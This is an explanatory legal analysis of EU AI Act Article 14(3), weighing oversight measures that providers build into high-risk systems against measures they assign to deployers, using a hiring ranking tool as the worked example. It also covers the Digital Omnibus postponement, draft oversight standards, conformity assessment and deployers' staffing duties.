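# Built-in and deployer-implemented human oversight measures under the EU AI Act

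## The two kinds of oversight measure and the people who must provide them

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. The Act sets detailed requirements for AI systems that can seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. One of these is human oversight. Under Article 14, the maker must design such a system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Article 14(3) allows two kinds of oversight measure, which can be used alone or together. The maker can build a measure into the system, or specify one for the organisation that uses the system to carry out.

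Suppose a software firm sells an employer a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. A recruiter at the employer looks at the ranking and decides whom to invite for interview.

### The firm, the employer and the tool

The software firm is the provider. Under the amended definitions, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* reproduces, a provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges money. A firm that paid contractors to write all the code can still be the provider if it sells the product under its own brand, though *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that it is unclear how much control or involvement a body needs before it counts as having a system developed.

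The employer is the deployer, meaning a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The recruiter is an individual doing a job for the deployer, and the Act has no single noun for that role. Here, "overseer" means the natural person to whom the deployer assigns human oversight.

One organisation can be both provider and deployer. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, so an employer that develops a ranking tool in-house and runs it under its own name holds both roles.

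The tool is a high-risk AI system, the category to which Article 14 applies. Article 6 sets out two ways a system can fall into this category. The first is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including employment. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example. A system with a listed use can fall outside the category if it poses no significant risk of harm. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus text in the Official Journal of the European Union, restates that the provider must then document its assessment before the system goes on the market. The second way is through Annex I, a list of EU product laws. An AI system is high-risk under this route if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. The Commission's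 example is an AI application in robot-assisted surgery.

The firm's descriptions of its tool affect the tool's legal classification, which depends on its intended purpose. This is the use the provider intends for the system, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the manual, sales material and technical documentation. A firm therefore cannot advertise a tool for ranking applicants and escape the rules by excluding hiring in its terms of service. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), such a disclaimer is insufficient if the provider's examples or product positioning promote the excluded use.

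Article 14(2) requires oversight to cover reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose. Such misuse is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. A likely example is a recruiter who, against the instructions, rejects the bottom half of the ranking without opening the applications.

The employer learns how to use the tool from the instructions for use, which the provider must supply under Article 13. These instructions must describe the oversight measures. For a measure that the employer is supposed to carry out, they are the main link between the provider that devised it and the people who will perform it.

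Before selling the tool, the firm must put it through a conformity assessment, which demonstrates whether a high-risk system meets the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. The assessment covers the design for oversight because Article 14 is in that section. Deployers' duties are in Section 3, so a tool can pass its assessment before any employer has chosen or trained a recruiter to oversee it.

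The assessment is also the baseline for judging later changes. A change is a substantial modification if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. According to the European Commission's FAQ, such a change may require a new assessment. Once the system is on sale, a national market surveillance authority checks and enforces compliance.

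### One measure of each kind

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* describes two kinds of oversight measure. Point (a) covers measures that the provider identifies and, "when technically feasible", builds into the system before it goes on the market or into service. Point (b) covers measures that the provider identifies before then and that are "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer".

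An override control is a built-in measure. The firm's interface could have a control next to each name in the ranking that lets the recruiter move a candidate up, restore an application the tool has marked for rejection, or set the whole ranking aside. The firm designs the control once, and every customer receives it.

A second review of rejections is a deployer-implemented measure. The instructions for use might require that, before the employer turns anyone down, a second recruiter reads the application without knowing what the first one decided. The firm can write that rule, but it has no staff at the employer's office to follow it. The employer has to find the second recruiter and give that person enough hours to read. (The Act itself demands confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification systems, under Article 14(5), and with exceptions even there. For a hiring tool,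 a second reviewer is something the provider may choose to specify.)

Neither measure does much alone. An override control is of little use to a recruiter who has two minutes per candidate, or whose manager expects the ranking to stand. A second reviewer who sees only a score of 41 out of 100 has little to review. Article 14(4) reflects this dependence in its list of what the system must enable overseers to do, as appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to:

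- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

Software can include a stop button, but awareness of automation bias also depends on training and on how an employer organises the work. Article 14(3) gives only a general test for the balance between the two kinds of measure: they must be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

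### Why the law starts with the maker

The Act follows the pattern of European product safety law. *Standardisation work in support of AI Act*, a set of slides by the Commission official André, describes it as product safety legislation for AI systems with an added layer for fundamental rights. Such laws place duties on the manufacturer first because the manufacturer controls the design and can correct a fault before the first unit leaves the factory. One assessment before sale then spares thousands of buyers from having to assess the product themselves, which most would do badly.

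The argument is stronger for AI than for many ordinary products because the buyer usually cannot inspect how the system works. According to the Commission's overview of the Act, it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision, which makes it hard to tell whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged, for instance in hiring. If the software firm has not built in a way to see which parts of an application lowered a candidate's rank, the employer will struggle to add one later.

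But a ranking harms people only when someone acts on it, so the comparison with a kettle or a lift is weaker here. The firm is absent when the recruiter decides, and it does not know how many applications the recruiter handles in a day or what happens to staff who often disagree with the tool. Article 14(1) concerns oversight of AI systems "during the period in which they are in use", and the deployer controls the system for most of that period. In recital 9 of the Digital Omnibus, the legislators similarly accepted that deployers' actions can also lead to harmful biases and discrimination. They therefore extended to deployers the permission to process sensitive personal data, under strict safeguards, to detect and correct bias.

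This is why the Act also places duties on deployers, the organisations that use the system. Article 26 requires them to staff human oversight, follow the instructions for use, and monitor the system.

### The timetable and the Digital Omnibus

None of these duties applies yet. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them shortly before then.

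| Type of high-risk system | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025. The proposal tied the start of the rules to the availability of standards and other support, with a latest possible date 16 months after the original one for Annex III uses and 12 months after it for Annex I products. The Parliament and the Council dropped the moving start and, as CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) records, settled on fixed dates. These are the same as the latest possible dates in the Commission's proposal. They adopted the law on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, days before the Annex III rules would have begun to apply.

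The legislators' reasons, given in recital 2, were that the technical standards, national authorities and assessment bodies were late, which made compliance a heavier burden than expected. Businesses had made the same point. Duball (2026) reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that more than 110 EU-based companies were among those lobbying for a two-year pause.

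The Omnibus left the wording of Article 14 unchanged, but some of its other changes affect the context in which oversight happens. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff, whereas previously they had to ensure a sufficient level of it. Under the amended definition of "safety component", a component has a safety function if the provider intends it to avert or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property. A feature that only adds convenience has no safety function, but it still counts as a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger people or property. The legislators also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where certain obligations under the Act do not apply directly, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the Slovenian regulator.

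Because of the postponement, no authority has yet penalised a provider or deployer under the high-risk rules. Oversight failures up to now fall under other laws, such as those on data protection, discrimination or product liability. According to the draft guidelines, a high-risk system already on the market at a cut-off date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could therefore go on using an old, unchanged ranking tool for years even though Article 14 never governed its design. For systems meant for use by public authorities, there is a final deadline of 2 August 2030.

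### What official guidance exists

The Commission was due to publish guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026. It missed that deadline, published a draft on 19 May, and took comments until 23 June. It appears not to have adopted a final version yet. The draft only helps a firm work out whether its ranking tool is high-risk. It does not cover which oversight measures the firm should build in and which it may leave to the employer. The draft is also not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

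In the same draft, the Commission announced further guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and on the obligations of providers and deployers. It is preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain, the series of companies that contribute to a system. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, reported in June 2026 that guidance on the substantial modification provisions was also in preparation. The newest document for deployers is the draft questionnaire in the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, which would help certain deployers with the assessment that Article 27 requires of them. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has a guideline on human oversight that offers practical recommendations until European standards are ready.

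Harmonised standards translate legal requirements into technical specifications, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, so those standards would turn the short phrases of Article 14 into something an engineer can test. Once the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system conforming to it meets the corresponding legal requirements. In May 2023, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a set of standards covering high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records two missed deadlines, in April and August 2025, and only one harmonised standard since.

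That standard is EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presented in July as the first in support of the Act. Its legal effect began on 14 October 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. It covers the provider's quality management system, meaning the firm's internal procedures, and does not replace a standard on oversight.

Older references to the draft standard on human oversight can mislead because its number has changed. In December 2025, AESIA still referred readers to prEN 18229-1, titled "Logging, Transparency and Human Oversight". CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists prEN 18229-1 as a draft on logging alone, which went out for comment on 28 May 2026. Human oversight has moved to prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards body, published that draft in its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August 2026 and took comments until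 7 October.

The table of contents that DIN has released shows that the draft closely follows the division in Article 14(3). One clause covers deployer-implemented measures, including the conditions for using them, their documentation and "limitations on residual risk", the risk that remains after other precautions. Another sets functional requirements for the means by which a person can disregard, override or reverse an output, or bring the system to a safe state. Other clauses cover testing for automation bias and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. DIN describes the intended readers as mainly organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so even the rules about what deployers will do are chiefly addressed to providers.

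The text could still change, although possibly by less than the comments call for. In *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), CEN and CENELEC announced an exceptional shortcut for AI standards. After a positive result at the comment stage, they skip the final formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. If they apply the shortcut to prEN 18229-3, an employers' association that objected in September to the clause on deployer-implemented measures might find it unchanged in the first edition.

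## How the provider chooses between building a measure in and assigning it to the deployer

The software firm must choose its mix of oversight measures before it sells the ranking tool. Article 14(3) governs that choice, and nearly every phrase in it affects how much the firm may leave to the employer.

### The wording of Article 14(3)

The Act gives no scale for judging whether measures are "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A tool that sends rejection emails by itself needs stronger measures than one that only ranks applications, because a recruiter still has time to catch a ranking error. Context matters too, because the same ranking is riskier at an employer with 4,000 applications for ten posts, where nobody will open the low-ranked ones, than at one with thirty applications. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes criteria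 for matching oversight to the severity and uncertainty of the risks.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a factory robot with a tool that assesses university applications. A robot that helps a worker with assembly might need a stop button or manual controls. For the admissions tool, it might be enough that a person can overrule or disregard the output and report problems to the provider. The draft European standard on human oversight also seems to treat time as a factor. Its table of contents, which DIN published, has a heading on "reaction timeframe" and separate headings for retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. A recruiter usually has days before a rejection goes out, so reviewing the output after the system ranks candidates may well be enough.

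The provider must ensure oversight through "either one or both" types of measure, and Article 14(3) states no preference between them.

"When technically feasible" appears only in point (a), next to the word "built". It could mean that the provider doesn't have to build in measures that are technically impossible, or that the provider must build in every measure that is possible. The phrase does not mention cost, so a feature is not technically infeasible just because it would take two engineers six months to build.

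The word "identified" appears in both points, so the firm has to specify, before the sale, what someone at the employer will do and at which step. A line in the manual such as "the employer shall ensure appropriate human oversight" does not do this. If the employer later invents a good safeguard of its own, oversight improves, but the firm has still failed to identify a measure in time.

A deployer-implemented measure must also be "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer". For example, a company with one HR manager cannot supply an independent second reviewer. Under *Article 9*, the European Commission's consolidated text on risk management, the provider must consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer, and the likely context of use. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which turns the Act into guiding questions for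 recruitment systems, asks whether such measures are "appropriate and feasible". If they are not, the provider can choose another measure or narrow the tool's intended purpose, for instance to employers with at least two trained recruiters.

### Can the provider leave everything to the deployer?

Suppose the firm could easily build a display showing which parts of an application lowered its rank, but decides not to build in any oversight measure. Instead, it writes in the instructions that recruiters should read every low-ranked application and look for errors.

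On a permissive reading, Article 14(3) lets the provider rely on deployer-implemented measures alone, even where it could build measures into the system. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the provider's duty as either embedding oversight measures in the system or specifying measures for deployers to implement. The words "either one or both" are the best argument for this reading. The legislators could have allowed deployer-implemented measures only where building measures in was infeasible, but they did not.

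The strict reading starts from Article 14(1), under which the system's design must make effective oversight possible, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", and instructions in a manual are not an interface tool. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, supports this reading. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 73*, oversight measures should guarantee "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself", and systems should include mechanisms that help the overseer decide whether, when and how to intervene. But the recital qualifies both statements with "appropriate", and a recital cannot create a duty that the articles lack. The measures should also guarantee the overseer's competence, training and authority, which software cannot supply alone.

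Article 9(5) gives the strict reading its strongest support. It sets out what the provider must ensure when it chooses risk management measures:

1. It eliminates or reduces risks through design and development, "in as far as technically feasible".
2. Where appropriate, it adds mitigation and control measures for risks that it cannot eliminate.
3. It gives deployers the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, training.

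An instruction to the employer to read low-ranked applications is a form of information, which is the third step. The firm in the example went straight to that step, although it could have built a display. The wording on feasibility is also almost the same as in Article 14(3)(a), which suggests that the legislators intended the same preference for design in both places.

There are two fair objections to applying Article 9(5)'s design-first rule to the choice of oversight measures. The first is that Article 9(5) does not expressly rank the items it lists. Their content still implies an order, because the second step deals with what the first could not eliminate. The standards bodies appear to read it that way too, since CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard that went out for comment in May, has a clause called "Hierarchy of risk control". The second objection is that,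 under Article 14(2), oversight is particularly for risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements, so the design-first rule arguably no longer applies when the provider chooses the kind of oversight. This is less convincing, because an override control or an explanation display is itself part of the system's design.

The drafting history also gives some support to the strict reading. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) reports that the legislators discussed shifting a significant part of oversight to users and deployers, but the final wording of Article 14 does not reflect this. It would be odd if a provider could make the same shift on its own through its manual.

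Deployers probably have to implement the oversight measures that a provider assigns to them, because Article 26 requires them to follow the instructions for use, and those instructions must describe the measures. *Regulating AI Agents*, however, claims that the Act does not oblige them to do so. If that is right, a system could lawfully reach the market under the permissive reading with no oversight measure that anyone has to carry out. Even if deployers do have this duty, a provider that relies only on them runs the risk that some will perform it badly.

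The strict reading can also go too far. If providers had to build in every technically possible measure, the words "either one" would have little use, and some of the resulting features would be pointless. For example, the firm could lock each application on the screen for three minutes to make recruiters read it, but a recruiter could wait out the three minutes without reading.

The most plausible position lies between the two. Article 14(3) permits a package of only deployer-implemented measures, but Articles 9(5) and 14(1) allow this only where the provider can show that building a measure in was infeasible or would have reduced the risk very little. The firm with the missing display could show neither. No court has ruled on the point, and the Commission could take a different view in its promised guidelines on the high-risk requirements.

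### The five abilities as a test of the whole package

Whichever reading is right, the package has to enable overseers to do the five things in Article 14(4), from understanding the system's limits to stopping it. The list applies "for the purpose of implementing paragraphs 1, 2 and 3", so it covers the measures as a whole, and the firm does not need a separate measure for each ability. An override control helps a recruiter reverse an output, and so does a rule that lets the recruiter use it without a manager's approval. If the tool comes without one of these, the recruiter has to rely more on the other.

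The deployer-only package from the example does poorly here. A recruiter can disregard the ranking without a special button, but interpreting it correctly is much harder without the display. The firm might argue that Article 14(4) asks only for what is "appropriate and proportionate", but that argument is less persuasive because the display is not difficult to build.

Having a person in the process is not enough to satisfy the test. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) compares Article 14 with Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 22 concerns decisions based "solely on automated processing", and the paper interprets it as requiring a human to take part in the decision, whereas Article 14 requires effective oversight. A recruiter who approves every ranking without reading it takes part in the decision but does not oversee the system.

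According to Sterz and colleagues, an effective overseer also needs four things: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to reduce the risk. The provider can do a lot to provide the power and knowledge, but self-control and intentions depend more on the workplace, for instance on whether the recruiter is exhausted or mainly wants to get through the applications by Friday. The paper also warns of "pseudo-options", which only appear to give a person influence, such as a stop button that does not work or a situation in which people ignore the overseer's actions by default. The provider can fix the button. But if hiring managers at the employer never look at the candidates a recruiter has restored, the override control is a pseudo-option even though the software works.

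Article 14(4) addresses this second problem only indirectly. It governs how the system "shall be provided to the deployer", so it applies to the software, instructions and any training material that the provider hands over. Laux and Ruschemeier find the same gap in the rule on automation bias. Psychological research attributes the bias partly to individual, motivational and organisational factors that the deployer controls, yet under Article 14 only the provider has a duty to enable awareness of it.

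### Sorting eight measures for the ranking tool

The table sorts eight measures the firm might consider. "Both" means the firm should build one part of the measure and the employer has to carry out another.

| Measure | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A control to move a candidate up or restore a rejected application | Built-in | It changes the tool's output, and only the firm can give every customer a version that works. |
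| A display of what raised or lowered each rank | Built-in | The information comes from inside the tool, where the employer cannot reach it. |
| A warning on applications unlike those used in testing, such as ones with unfamiliar foreign degrees | Built-in | The firm knows what it tested. The recruiter does not. |
| A way to stop the ranking and continue by hand | Both | The firm builds the stop function and makes sure no applications disappear. The employer needs staff who can take over. |
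| A second, blind review before each rejection | Both | The software can hide the first decision and hold back the rejection. The employer supplies the reviewer. |
| A monthly check of a random sample of rejections | Both | The tool can draw the sample fairly. People at the employer have to judge it. |
| Training on automation bias | Deployer-implemented | The firm can write the material, but the employer decides who attends and when. |
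| A limit on applications per recruiter per day | Deployer-implemented | The employer controls staffing and deadlines. |

The second review shows that a measure's name does not determine its type. It is purely deployer-implemented when it is only a rule in the manual, but becomes partly built in when the firm adds a lock that holds every rejection until a second person has recorded a decision. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* similarly asks whether the provider has embedded measures through "mandatory human intervention steps". The lock prevents a busy employer from quietly dropping the review, though it cannot make the second reviewer read carefully.

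The daily limit is the most debatable entry. The firm could build in a hard cap of, say, 80 applications per recruiter, but it does not know which jobs its customers are hiring for. A cap that is sensible for warehouse jobs with one-page forms would be far too high for senior engineering jobs with long CVs. The employer should therefore set the limit, though the firm could reasonably add a counter that warns recruiters when they are moving unusually fast.

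Under the permissive reading, a firm could replace the first three measures with instructions, but these are the three for which an employer has no good substitute.

### The paper trail from risk to instruction

The firm has to document its choices, starting with the risk management system under Article 9. Suppose it finds that the tool gives low ranks to people who took time out to raise children. It first changes the design so that gaps in employment count for less. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the gaps also affect other parts of the score, such as recent experience. The firm adds the explanation display and the lock on rejections as controls. It then writes the instruction for the second review and prepares training material.

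After that, the firm must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The draft risk management standard would require the firm to set objective criteria for this judgement, but does not specify acceptable levels of risk. Two firms with near-identical tools could therefore both follow the standard while setting different limits and leaving different amounts of risk for employers to handle.

Article 9(3) further limits the exercise to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development, design or adequate technical information. An employer that marks recruiters down for disagreeing with the ranking, for example, creates a serious risk to oversight. The provider can warn against the practice but can hardly prevent it through design, and it may conclude that the risk falls outside its risk management.

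The next document is the technical documentation, whose minimum contents appear in the European Commission's *Annex IV*. Several of its items concern oversight:

- an assessment of the oversight measures needed, including technical measures that help deployers interpret the output
- decisions about trade-offs in the technical solutions the provider adopted to meet the requirements
- the testing procedures, with test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
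- a detailed description of the risk management system

None of these items expressly requires the provider to explain why it assigned a measure to the deployer when it could have built it in. The entry on trade-offs comes closest, but it covers only the solutions the provider adopted. A firm could complete every heading without mentioning a display it decided not to build. The strict reading would have little practical effect unless assessors asked for that explanation themselves. Smaller firms' files may also be less detailed, since the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists simpler documentation for small and medium-sized enterprises and small mid-caps among the changes made in July.

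The employer sees the last document in the trail, the instructions for use. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, point 3(d), these must include the human oversight measures and the technical measures that help deployers interpret the output. They must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may lead to risks. For the second review, the instructions should therefore explain the procedure and the problem with career breaks that makes it necessary, so that the reviewer knows to look for that problem.

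The Act does not require the provider to give deployers the technical documentation, which is meant for authorities and assessment bodies. A deployer learns what it has to do, but usually not which alternatives the provider considered and rejected.

### What an assessor can check

Under Article 43, the provider of a hiring tool carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body. The provider is therefore the first to assess its own choice between building a measure in and assigning it to the deployer.

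An assessor can test a built-in measure directly, by restoring an application and seeing whether it comes back. For a deployer-implemented measure, the assessor can only read the instruction, judge whether an ordinary employer could follow it, and look at the training material and any trial results. The assessor cannot find out whether a future customer will carry the measure out. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which matches the Act's requirements to verification methods, reflects this difference. Its check for manual override is that an operator can take control of the system at any time, while its check for organisational oversight is that mechanisms are "defined and documented".

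Built-in features can narrow the gap after the sale. If the tool logs who reviewed each rejection and how long the application was open, the employer and the authorities can inspect the record later. Recital 73 similarly suggests that, for the two-person check in biometric identification, automatically recording the separate verifications in the system's logs could be sufficient. A log can show that a second person clicked, but it is weak evidence that the person thought about the decision.

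The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) discusses how much an assessor should demand. It describes a range of approaches, from checklists to experiments. Its sample checklist covers whether the overseer has been made aware of the tendency to overtrust AI, whether the overseer has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. Such a list is cheap and familiar to auditors, but a firm or employer could tick every box while its overseers miss most of the errors. Deciding where the list should end is also hard, since one could add items on skills, working hours and much else.

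Checklists are less informative about measures the provider leaves to the deployer than about those it builds in. Checking for a stop button comes close to testing it, because the assessor can press it, but ticking "adequate training" reveals very little about what the recruiter learned.

At the other end of the range, researchers propose having overseers monitor a system for a set period and measuring whether they notice faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override the decisions that need overriding. A controlled experiment could also compare several designs. For the ranking tool, the firm might give recruiters 200 applications, 20 of which the tool has wrongly placed near the bottom, and count how many of the 20 they move back up. It would also have to count the correct rankings they wrongly change, because otherwise a recruiter who overrode every ranking would get a perfect score.

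Langer and colleagues acknowledge that this is expensive. It takes people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, often several studies, and a rule for when to repeat them, such as after a software update or a change of staff. In the ranking test, if recruiters restored 15 of the 20 applications, the success rate would be 75%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 51% to 91% even if each case were independent. The firm would need many more cases, at further expense, to distinguish good oversight from a success rate near 50%. Results from one context may also not apply in another.

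They suggest combining checklists with experiments, using experiments where a checklist does not give a clear enough result. This seems sensible, and the division in Article 14(3) offers a way to apply it. An assessor could accept a simple functional check for most built-in controls and ask for trial evidence where the provider relies heavily on the judgement of the deployer's staff. Some questions would still be difficult. For example, no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so testers would first have to agree on which rankings were wrong.

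The paper's sharpest warning is that, without concrete standards, a provider can defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best one possible. Article 9 partly addresses this by requiring the provider to test the system before it goes on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds the provider has defined in advance. The testing must ensure compliance with all the requirements in that section of the Act, including Article 14. The firm should therefore decide, before it runs the trial, how many of the 20 misplaced applications recruiters need to find. However, the firm still chooses the number, and a provider could argue that Article 9 covers tests of the software and not of the people using it.

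Article 9(7) also allows testing in real-world conditions, so the firm could test the second review with a few employers before launch. It would learn whether recruiters can follow the instruction and whether the review catches mistakes. But the results would cover only those employers' recruiters, who would probably be volunteers who knew they were being watched. Later customers would still have to make the measure work with their own staff.

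## What the deployer must do, and where its duties stop

Once the employer buys the ranking tool, it has its own duties under Article 26. Most of these duties refer to the instructions for use, so what the employer must do depends partly on how well the software firm wrote those instructions. The main exception is the rule on who may act as overseer, which applies whatever the instructions contain.

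### Following the instructions, monitoring and keeping logs

Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 26*, which the Digital Omnibus left unchanged, requires deployers to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure that they use the system according to the instructions. An employer would have to do more than hand recruiters the manual. If the manual calls for a second review before each rejection, the employer has to write that step into its hiring procedure, give someone time to do it, and check periodically that it happens.

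Article 26(3) lets the deployer decide how to use its own staff and other resources when "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". The employer can therefore choose which recruiter does the second review and whether that person reviews the rejections daily or weekly. The quoted phrase also presupposes that the deployer carries out the measures, which is a good reason to doubt the claim in *Regulating AI Agents* that deployers have no duty to do so. Under the same paragraph, the deployer's other obligations in EU and national law still apply, so following the provider's instructions is not in itself a defence to a discrimination claim.

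The employer must ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's intended purpose. If it enters a five-year-old job description, the tool ranks candidates for the wrong job, and a recruiter may not notice from the scores.

The employer must also monitor the tool "on the basis of the instructions for use". Useful instructions would name something to watch, such as the share of rejected applicants who had taken a career break, and a level at which the employer should look into it. What the employer has to do next depends on what it finds:

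- It passes relevant information to the provider, which has to keep collecting evidence on how its product performs after the sale.
- If it has reason to consider that using the tool as instructed may create a risk within the meaning of Article 79(1), it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use.
- If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

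The definition of a serious incident in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an unofficial consolidated text, includes the infringement of EU law obligations intended to protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by the ranking tool could therefore qualify, even without physical injury. The employer stays involved after reporting a risk, because Article 20(2) requires the provider to investigate the causes together with the deployer that reported it. Banks and other financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules of financial services law.

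Article 26(6) requires the employer to keep the logs that the system generates automatically, if they are under its control. It must keep them for a period suited to the tool's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If the tool runs on the software firm's servers, the firm may control the logs, and Article 19 gives it a matching duty. The employer would do well to find out in advance who holds them. Six months may be too short for a hiring tool, since a rejected candidate could bring a claim later, but data protection law limits how long the employer can keep personal data.

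### How the staffing duty entered the Act

The early drafts called the deployer the "user" and gave it much less to do. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) compares the Commission's proposal of April 2021 with a leaked version dated January. The leaked version required providers to specify organisational measures for oversight and users to follow them, including ensuring that overseers could decide not to use the system or its outputs "without any reason to fear negative consequences".

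The Commission dropped this from the April proposal and stressed users' discretion in organising their own resources. The need for competence, training and authority appeared only in the recitals. Users had to follow the instructions and monitor the system, but they had no direct duty of human oversight.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found this somewhat strange. They warned that a provider willing to take high regulatory risks might write instructions that did not demand rigorous oversight, and that a user that followed them would not be liable. But they added that the user's remaining duties created some liability, and that people affected by a system might be able to rely on those duties in national tort actions.

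The final Act made competence, training and authority binding requirements in Article 26(2) and added "the necessary support". Deployers must assign human oversight to natural persons who have all four. An employer cannot satisfy this by naming its HR department as overseer, but the provision does not seem to rule out an agency recruiter.

Article 26(2) addresses much of the warning. Unlike the paragraphs on use and monitoring, it does not mention the instructions, so an employer with a lax manual still breaches the Act if it leaves the ranking to an untrained intern. But because the Article requires "necessary" competence, an employer could argue that recruiters need only the competence that the provider's measures call for, and that if the manual requires only a glance at the list, being able to read it is enough. Article 26(3) gives this argument some support because it refers to the measures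 "indicated by the provider".

The more plausible standard for judging competence is the purpose of oversight in Article 14(2), which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If the employer's reading were right, Article 26(2) would add very little to the duty to follow the instructions, and the legislators would have had no reason to move its requirement out of the recitals.

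But even on the stricter reading, Article 26(2) governs only who does the overseeing. If the provider has not specified a second review or a monthly sample check, the article does not oblige the employer to introduce one, and to that extent the warning from 2021 still holds.

The protection from negative consequences was not restored. Article 14(4) covers the overseer's ability to decide against using the system, but it does not stop an employer from marking down a recruiter who oversees a ranking tool and often decides against using it. The word "support" may cover some of this protection. National law could go further, because such recruiters are workers, and Article 2(11) allows Member States to keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, and to allow collective agreements that do the same.

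### What competence, training, authority and support demand

The Act defines none of these four words. Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight that help clarify what the words mean: power to intervene, access to knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. Knowledge here includes recognising an action that would reduce the risk, self-control includes following a decision through, and fitting intentions include giving suitable weight to other interests.

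Overseers are effective if and only if they meet all four conditions. Each is a matter of degree, so a recruiter might know enough to oversee a ranking of warehouse staff but not one of surgeons. On this account, a person with the power, knowledge and self-control is also morally responsible for the outcome, so a recruiter who lacks one of them should not take the moral blame for a bad ranking. The researchers caution against treating this as a definition of legal responsibility, which differs between legal systems.

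Competence mostly consists of knowing what to do and being able to do it, so it is not one of the four conditions. For the ranking tool, the recruiter needs to understand both what the scores reflect and what makes someone good at the job. A data analyst who has never hired a nurse will struggle to tell whether a surprising ranking is wrong.

Training is the only one of the sixteen factors in the researchers' overview that can help with all four conditions. People who encounter system errors in training can become better at spotting them later, so the employer could give new recruiters practice rankings that contain known mistakes. An hour of slides on responsible AI would be much weaker evidence that a recruiter has the "necessary" training.

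Authority corresponds most closely to the power to intervene. The recruiter needs both the override control and permission to use it. If a manager must approve every override, the manager has the authority and, under Article 26(2), would also need the competence and training.

Support is the vaguest requirement, and probably the easiest for employers to neglect. It could include enough time, a colleague to ask about odd results, and a job that a normal person can do attentively all day. In an example from Sterz and colleagues, a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles loses focus because nothing ever happens. Someone reading the 200th application of the day might well lose focus too.

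They also describe a role conflict in hiring. The same person may have to reduce unfairness in the ranking and, as HR manager, invite only the best candidates. These tasks conflict if the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable on paper. The employer could assign the tasks to different people. A small employer may not be able to, but it can at least avoid judging recruiters solely on how quickly they fill vacancies.

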